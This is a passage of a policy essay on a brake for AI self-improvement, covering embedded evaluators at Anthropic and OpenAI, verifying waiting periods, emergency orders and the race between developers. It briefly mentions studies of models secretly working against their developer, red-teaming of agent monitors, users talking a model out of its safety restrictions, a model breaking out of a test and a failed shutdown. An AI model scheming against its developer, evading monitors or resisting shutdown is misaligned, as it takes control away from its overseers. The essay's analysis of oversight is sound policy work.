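A week later Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that comes close to Amodei's promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement, which is the strongest of three levels that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level by reviewing the discussion of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove some information.

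OpenAI tried a more restricted arrangement in the summer, before Altman's pledge. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Anthropic, from October | OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI, from November |
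|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Ongoing | Three weeks | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project; no access to Slack |
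| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can remove narrow categories of information; METR can object publicly | A broad summary; the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI removed | Apollo will publish two reports, with possible redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR's access at Anthropic still excludes customers' data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

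Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. His most important point for a brake is that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. Both projects are useful, but Anthropic could not use either to check whether OpenAI had slowed down.

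Evaluators also need to be able to look for records themselves. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The Indian Express reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They noticed the gaps because they knew roughly what should have been there, but an evaluator checking a secret project might not know that anything was missing.

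A brake that several companies apply together would also need evaluators who can examine every company by the same standard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a limited precedent, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same few weeks.

### Trade secrets and independence

The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. According to The Indian Express, the safeguards under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Information about a model's risks can also be what a company regards as crucial intellectual property, so the two sides can't simply separate one from the other. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's acceleration had the same problem.

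The rule against working at two companies would protect secrets, but applying it to whole organisations could make a shared slowdown harder to check. One organisation could instead send a separate team to each company, with all the teams using the same methods and sharing only their conclusions. METR already works somewhat like this at Anthropic. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

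Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, but says it will try to share it, after internal approval, when the need is great enough. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adds that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. That same information would confirm a delay to a training run. Evaluators can see much that the public can't, so rivals would have to rely on the evaluators' conclusions.

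That makes independence essential, but the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it examines, and Clubic adds that it should not depend on that company financially or operationally. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. The evaluators' open letter opposes such commercial ties. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep a valuable partner happy.

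Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. METR and Redwood acknowledged that when they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, they considered the risk that it would deter developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An AI company can decline to invite an evaluator back after a critical report, a power that banks don't have over their supervisors. Evaluators who confirm a slowdown to rivals should therefore have access that the company can't withdraw while the slowdown lasts.

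### Confirming a waiting period

Reports differ on whether Anthropic's 14-day wait has taken effect. InfoCom describes it as something the company plans to try, while Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a less reliable source, describes a rule already in force. An embedded evaluator could settle this by reading the company's instructions to staff, but would need considerably more evidence to confirm that people and agents obey the rule.

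| What the evaluator has to confirm | What the evaluator needs to see | How the company could get round the check |
|---|---|---|
| The wait began at the right time | Dates of saved copies of the model and of its first use by staff | Use an unfinished copy before the wait begins |
| No copy of the model is missing from the records | A list of every place that stores the model, with records of who opened it | Keep an unlisted copy at another site |
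| The log includes every job that used the model | Records from the software that assigns jobs to chips, and the chips' total running time | Run jobs that bypass the log |
| Exempt jobs really were safety work | Requests and results from a random sample of jobs; private interviews with staff | Describe capability research as safety work |
| The results did not reach the next model early | Changes to its code and training data | Pass on ideas in conversation |

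Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that METR's team is large enough for this kind of work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but checking a waiting period is a much narrower task.

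Suppose staff run 20,000 jobs on the new model during the wait and label them all as safety work, but 1% are really capability research. If the evaluators read 300 jobs chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the mislabeled jobs. At 15 minutes a job, the reading takes 75 hours, which is less than two working days for a team of six. But random checks would probably miss a single important violation, because any particular job has only a 1.5% chance of being among the 300. To find it, the evaluators would need a tip from an employee or a trace of its results in the next model.

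The check also fails if the log is incomplete. If the records of a 10,000-chip cluster leave 2% of its running time unexplained, the gap is equivalent to 200 chips, enough for six of the 32-chip experiments. The evaluators should therefore try to defeat the log, for example by launching a harmless job that calls the waiting model without permission and seeing whether the system blocks and records it. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI in the summer are a good reason not to take the controls on trust. In March, a METR staff member had also found several new weaknesses at Anthropic during three weeks of attacking part of the systems that monitor the company's agents.

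None of these checks requires access to the model's architecture, which is the main thing METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes. The evaluators would have to read research requests, which may contain valuable ideas, but they could do so on the company's own computers. The four projects that OpenAI announced in November would not be enough, because none of them checks the company's commitments. Even an evaluator with full access could miss a copy of the model in an undisclosed building, so the parties would still need chip records and inspections to look for such buildings.

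For each wait, the evaluators could publish the start and end dates, the number of jobs they sampled, the violations they found and the share of running time they could not explain. A rival would learn very little from these figures about how to train a better model. The evaluators would have to publish them within days, because a rival that learned of a violation three months after a 14-day wait would already have lost the time. CNA reports that METR asked developers in October to allow timely publication.

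## Deciding who can order a slowdown and enforce it

Embedded evaluators may discover that a company is breaking a waiting period, but they can't make it stop. Somebody has to rule on the evidence, order the slowdown and punish a company that ignores the order. One body could do all three, or several could divide the work.

### Five possible adjudicators

| Adjudicator | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Power to compel |
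|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or board | Minutes to days | Highest, with access to all the company's data | None from the company's own interests | Complete, but only inside the company |
| Outside auditor | Days to months | High, if the company gives access | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | None beyond publishing or alerting officials |
| National regulator | Days with emergency powers, otherwise months | Depends on hiring and access to data | Separate from the companies but exposed to politics | Strong within the country |
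| Court | Hours for a temporary order, years for a final judgment | Low without expert witnesses | Highest | Strong, but only after somebody sues |
| International body | Years to set up, then months to decide | Could be high | Depends on its member states | Weak unless powerful states enforce its rulings |

A quick ruling matters because the research continues while the adjudicator deliberates. If progress were ten times faster than before, a developer could make what used to be a decade's worth of progress during a year-long lawsuit.

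A company's own managers can act fastest, though they don't always. OpenAI expects its staff to stop a suspicious run within half an hour, but Anthropic took almost four months to rule on its own acceleration threshold. Amodei wants AI companies to have more separation of power than ordinary firms, and in his June essay he gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. The trust is an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. It might overrule a chief executive who refused to slow development, but a rival has little reason to rely on a body that belongs to its competitor.

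Courts are the most independent of the five, and they can be quick in an emergency. Under American workplace-safety law, officials can ask a federal judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer. But a judge knows little about AI research and would depend on experts the two sides choose.

No international body has power over AI developers. The nearest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, can each veto the council's response.

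No adjudicator does well on every count, so dividing the job makes sense. An evaluator already working inside the company can supply the facts within days, a regulator can issue a short order, and a court can review that order while it is in force.

### What existing law allows

The European Commission has the broadest powers written specifically for AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the category that includes Claude and GPT. Articles 91 to 93 allow it to demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's introductory notes list models that train other models as a possible source of large-scale risk.

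But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A developer could use a new model for months to build its successor before selling the new model in Europe. Once the model is on sale, the provider must reduce serious risks from the model's development and use, so the Commission could argue that its powers extend to research inside the company. This argument is untested, and those powers would apply too late if the model had already done most of its work on its successor.

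State laws in the United States cover what AI companies do internally, but only to collect information. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Amodei describes both laws, along with SB 315 in Illinois, as transparency legislation. An official who learned from these reports that a model was dangerous would need another law to stop it.

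The federal arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the White House accord of September, six companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so no official could use it to make a company replace an auditor it had dismissed.

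### How the government stopped Fable 5

The US government has nonetheless used export controls to halt a frontier model. A directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On 12 June Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The dispute seems to have been about whether users could talk Fable 5 out of its safety restrictions (TechRadar, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*). Anthropic objected that it had not seen evidence of a broad or universal way to do this. The Commerce Department then lifted its restrictions, and Anthropic restored worldwide access about two weeks after the shutdown (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

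So officials can act quickly without a new law. The statute behind US export controls also exempts such decisions from most of the court review that other agency decisions face. The directive applied inside the company too, since it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But it would have been a poor way to slow self-improvement, because it didn't prohibit American researchers from using the models to build their successors, and AI agents have no nationality.

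In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks officials must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it later. But he thinks this first use of the power was terribly ad hoc and permanently damaged relations with American allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. The episode supports both points, because the order worked within hours but the public still can't judge whether it was justified.

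### Amodei's proposals, from release to training

Two days before the directive, Amodei had asked for a formal power of this kind. His June essay proposes a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test frontier models for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with each violation. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

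The comparison with aviation fits the release of AI models better than it fits self-improvement. An aircraft endangers few people until it flies, so a regulator can wait to act until someone wants to fly it. But a model can speed up research or break out of a test before its developer has decided whether to sell it. In June, Amodei left open the possibility of stricter rules if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

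By the autumn Anthropic had extended the idea to internal use. A draft bill it had circulated to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to halt a dangerous model, including its use inside the company. The department could support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the burden of proof must not be so high that the government can never use the power. Mowshowitz objects that the evaluator, whom the company would choose, might be the government's only source of information inside the company.

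In November Amodei extended the proposal to training. Diario TI reports that developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. When training begins there is no finished model to test, but an assessor can test the systems that will guard and monitor it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also have to test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that regulators would have to follow a defined administrative process. Amodei did not specify how long that process could take, which matters because the power is meant to stop a fast self-improvement loop.

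### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed power to stop internal work is in a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". After a preliminary finding, the Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order, without notice if the danger left no time for it. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington.

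The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted material at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Fast AI self-improvement calls for this division of labour, in which the evaluator, the official and the judge each do what they do best.

The weakness of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is in what triggers an order. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A doubling in the pace of research would not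 by itself meet this definition. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold by July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from that month's models was low. On that evidence, the Secretary could hardly have issued an order.

The Act would also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary in charge could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in two years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the Act would not cover the new model. The Under Secretary should be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it, or the Act should cover any model that a frontier developer uses for capability research.

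*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

### Bills that would ban self-improvement or require an off switch

Representative Greg Casar said the bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not use the term. It proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place. Individuals who violated either could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

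The pause would slow the loop immediately, which none of the narrower bills would do. But the ban covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might apply that to models already on sale in 2026. Because violators could go to prison, the law would have to specify the tests that separate a legal model from an illegal one. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it.

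Two other bills would supply parts of a brake. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). OpenAI's failed shutdown in September shows why a law might require this. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit large systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because the bill ties compliance to deployment, it would do less to constrain a developer that kept its best model inside the company.

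Britain has nothing comparable. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Anyone who wants a federal brake must also decide what happens to state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The idea returned in June 2026 in the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan that later became the FRONTIER Act and 11 other bills. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but would still let them regulate how people use it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill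 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports opposition from labour unions and consumer advocates.

Supporters of a single federal standard have a reasonable case. A developer that has to satisfy several states may spend its safety staff's time writing the same report in different formats. Cimino points out that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He adds that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that doesn't constrain state or federal regulation. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting.

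The opposing case is that Congress may act too slowly or pass a weak law. Mowshowitz quotes and supports a passage in which Amodei now argues that any federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas. Anthropic's leaked draft took the opposite approach, and Cimino promised to revise it so that states could regulate matters such as a company's ability to shut down a model. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued on X that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its essays propose.

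Having every developer file one national incident report instead of separate state reports would do little to weaken a brake on AI development. A state's power to stop dangerous research is harder to replace, and Congress should override it only after creating an equally strong federal power. The three-year freeze on state rules about building models would probably block the cap on AI-run research that California's governor has recommended. The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act might allow it.

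### Whether liability is enough

Some people would rather let courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. The advantages are that a judge can examine damage that has already happened instead of an official's forecast, and that nobody gets the power to stop an industry. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wants criminal penalties as well, though he would combine them with a ban on self-improving AI.

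Liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $15 billion. A safer method that removed the risk for $50 billion would be worth the money to society but not to the shareholders.

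Self-improvement also makes it harder to prove who caused a harm. A flaw might pass through several generations of models before it did any damage, and the developer's AI agents might have written most of the records. Amodei therefore wants regulation in addition to liability, and opposes letting companies escape lawsuits by showing they complied with it. That combination is right because a regulator can act before harm occurs, and a lawsuit can later expose what the regulator missed.

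Some states are already asking courts to restrict self-improving AI before it causes harm. In October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged effects on children. Their requests include a bar on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports. No court has established the allegations. The suits rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A judge who accepted every claim about children could still find that those claims had little to do with how OpenAI trains its next model.

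### Who benefits from the rules, and who restrains the official

Anthropic has helped write many of these proposals, and critics think it will profit from them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker that rules made for firms with large legal teams let those firms write the rules and shut out competitors. Hot Air claims that Anthropic and its associates have financial and personal ties to the safety organisations that would do the auditing.

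The rules would spare most small companies, because they apply only above high thresholds of computing power and spending. They would also cost Anthropic money and could delay its models. But a newcomer that grew large enough to threaten the leaders would face all the requirements at once, while a general slowdown would help whoever was ahead when it began. The concern about auditors is also fair, since few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked together. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring verification organisations to disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence from the industry, and by having Congress's own auditors report on this every year. The developer would still choose its verifier, though, so it could look for a lenient one. Having a regulator assign verifiers would prevent this.

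Le Pogam also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair to the June essay, which demands protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but an official could still halt one company and leave its rival alone, or threaten to. The FRONTIER Act would require the official to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for ending it, and Congress would receive a copy. The Act would also be the only basis on which federal officials could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk, which should discourage improvised orders. These rules don't address a threat made over the telephone, because there is no order for a court to review. The law should also require officials to put any request to suspend a model in writing and report it to Congress.

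An official may also refuse to use the power. The president, who can fire the Commerce Secretary, told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence." Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consider a verifier's warning but could then decline to act on it. If the Secretary had to answer in writing by a deadline, and the verifier could ask a court to enforce that deadline, inaction would be visible and open to challenge.

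### A specimen order

Suppose an American company, Northfield, has just trained a model called N-5 and is using it to develop N-6. The order below would bar N-5 from capability research. Its structure comes from the FRONTIER Act, which is only a bill, so the last column shows what existing laws could support.

| Part | Terms of the order | Support in current law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evaluators' central estimate is that Northfield's models are improving at least twice as fast as a baseline fixed in advance, and AI plausibly explains a substantial part of this | No US law names acceleration. The EU could act only on a serious, large-scale risk |
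| Evidence | The evaluators' signed report, the unredacted data, and a log of every job that used N-5 | The EU can demand documents and access to a model on its market. California receives summaries of internal-use risk |
| Deadline | Northfield stops within 24 hours and confirms this within 72. The order ends after 45 days unless the regulator makes a fresh finding | US export controls can take effect immediately |
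| Scope | No capability research with N-5, its unfinished copies or altered versions. Safety work, older models and customers' use may continue | US export controls can bar foreign nationals from using the model. The EU can withdraw it from sale |
| Appeal | A hearing within seven days, at which the regulator must justify the order, and a court ruling within 21. The order applies in the meantime | EU courts can review the Commission's decisions. Review of US export controls is very limited |
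| Penalty | $10 million or 0.1% of annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for each day of violation, and prosecution for deliberate concealment | EU fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or criminal penalties for wilful violations of US export controls |

The order's trigger and scope have the least support in existing law. The EU's clearest power would take N-5 away from customers but let Northfield's researchers keep using it on N-6, which is the opposite of what the order is meant to do. Export controls would remove some of those researchers but leave the agents working. No regulator could combine the other entries to create the order, because they come from different governments and the laws have different purposes.

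If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have most of the legal provisions needed for an order's deadline, scope and appeal. The Act's trigger would need to be amended so that the Secretary could issue a short order on evidence of acceleration alone. A 45-day restriction on one use of one model is easy to reverse, so it can reasonably require less proof than a ban on developing N-6. For a longer halt, the Secretary should still have to show a catastrophic risk.

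The penalty also goes beyond the Act, which caps fines at $10 million per violation per day. Under that cap, a single violation lasting 45 days would cost Northfield at most $450 million, and a company that expected a lasting lead might decide to pay. With annual revenue of $60 billion, Northfield would owe $2.7 billion under the 0.1% rule, and the people who gave the instruction to continue could face prosecution.

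## Getting rival companies and countries to slow down together

Northfield would find it much easier to obey an order to stop if its rivals had to stop too. Otherwise it would fall further behind them every week it complied. Its managers might sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still fight any order that applied only to Northfield.

### Why developers race when they would all rather slow down

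Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives A's payoff in each case, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| What A and B do | No agreement | Pact that lapses if both break it | Law that penalises anyone who races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B slows | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A slows, B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
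| Both race | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Without an agreement, A gains a point by racing whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down.

In the last two columns, inspectors catch a racing developer half the time and the penalty is 4 points, so racing loses a developer 2 points on average. Under the pact, A should slow if it expects B to slow, but race if it expects B to race. If q is the probability that B slows, A can expect 3q points from slowing and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should slow only if q is above 50%. If the inspectors caught 90% of racers, a q of 28% would be enough.

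Quick detection also helps, because A can resume work before it has lost much. Suppose this raises A's payoff from 0 to 0.8 when A slows and B races. A then needs only 17% confidence that B will slow for slowing to be worthwhile, even if inspectors catch only half of all racers.

If a law makes slowing down the better choice for a company whatever its rival does, the company doesn't have to trust its rival. Congress could pass such a law for American companies. Nobody could impose one on both the United States and China, so the two countries would need a pact, and each would have to believe the other would keep it.

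Slowing down alone can still make sense if a developer thinks its own research is a large part of the danger. Suppose A scores a two-way race at −5 because of the risk, and thinks that slowing down alone would reduce the risk enough to raise the score to −3. A should then slow down even if it is certain that B will race.

Häggström goes further and argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it, while the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it. Anthropic objected in June that a lone pause would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. If the leader stops and nobody follows, the next company builds an equally capable model a few months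 later. The case for SURA therefore rests mostly on raising awareness, in the hope that a dramatic stop would persuade governments or rivals to act.

### What slowing down alone costs

In the worked example of a waiting period, a 75-day wait delayed the fifth model by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by about one. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he puts their lead over Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months. The table uses three months for "a few months" and shows the case where only one company waits.

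| Lead over | Before any wait | After 14-day waits | After 75-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest American rival | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month behind |
| Chinese developers, low estimate | 6 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Chinese developers, high estimate | 12 months | 11 months | 8 months |

A company that adopted the 75-day wait alone would probably lose first place among American developers but stay ahead of its Chinese rivals. If a law imposed the wait on every American developer, they would keep their relative positions, and only their lead over China would shrink. This plausibly explains why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while asking Congress for 60 to 90.

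When research is accelerating, measuring a delay in months can understate how far the company falls behind. In the illustration, a rival that doesn't wait finishes Model 5 when the waiting company has finished only Model 2. But if each new model speeds up research by only 10%, the four 75-day waits before Model 5 set the company back about a month in total. A company that wants to set an example will therefore lose the least ground by doing so now, while the feedback loop is weak.

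### What companies have promised and withdrawn

Anthropic's scaling policy used to commit it to pause development, even alone, if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

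Four months later, Anthropic wrote only that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. The old pledge depended on Anthropic's own safeguards, whereas the new statement depends on its rivals and on verification systems that don't exist yet. It is also a prediction, which is weaker than a promise. But it may be more honest, since the company had shown that it would withdraw a pledge that committed it to stopping alone.

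OpenAI's condition works in the opposite direction. Its framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce its decision publicly. But because both companies tie their restraint to their competitors' behaviour, one careless release could still lead OpenAI to lower its standards and give Anthropic a reason not to slow down.

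Companies that each promise to slow down if the others do may wait for one another indefinitely. Treaties often avoid this by taking effect once enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals needed ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. It took effect in 1989, less than two years after its signing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 countries it names and has never taken effect. Developers could agree to begin a waiting period once companies with, say, 80% of the computing power used for frontier training had signed. A single holdout could then not block the agreement, though it could still gain from staying outside.

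Many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown want to have that option. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reece (2026) quotes its statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, names Amodei, Jack Clark, Dean Ball and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, among the signatories. Ball opposes banning the kind of self-improvement he sees in 2026, so his signature suggests that people can support building a brake even if they disagree about using it.

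The letter doesn't commit any company to slow down, although Anthropic endorsed it. But employees have some power too. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company that broke a public promise to slow down could lose some of its researchers. That would give companies more reason not to race, even without a new law.

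Amodei's September essay drew more support from other chief executives than the 2023 pause letter had. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman agreed and said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

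Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted the call to slow down, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reports, and implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Nvidia sells chips that a slowdown might leave idle. Meta's refusal matters more for a voluntary pact, because Meta trains large models and could take researchers and customers from companies that slowed down.

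### What competition law allows

In the second step of Amodei's plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support."

The main obstacle to a joint slowdown by companies in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better products looks similar. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete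 on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

Good intentions might not protect AI companies in court, even though they would be holding back a danger rather than a safety improvement, as the carmakers did. In the 1970s a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise.

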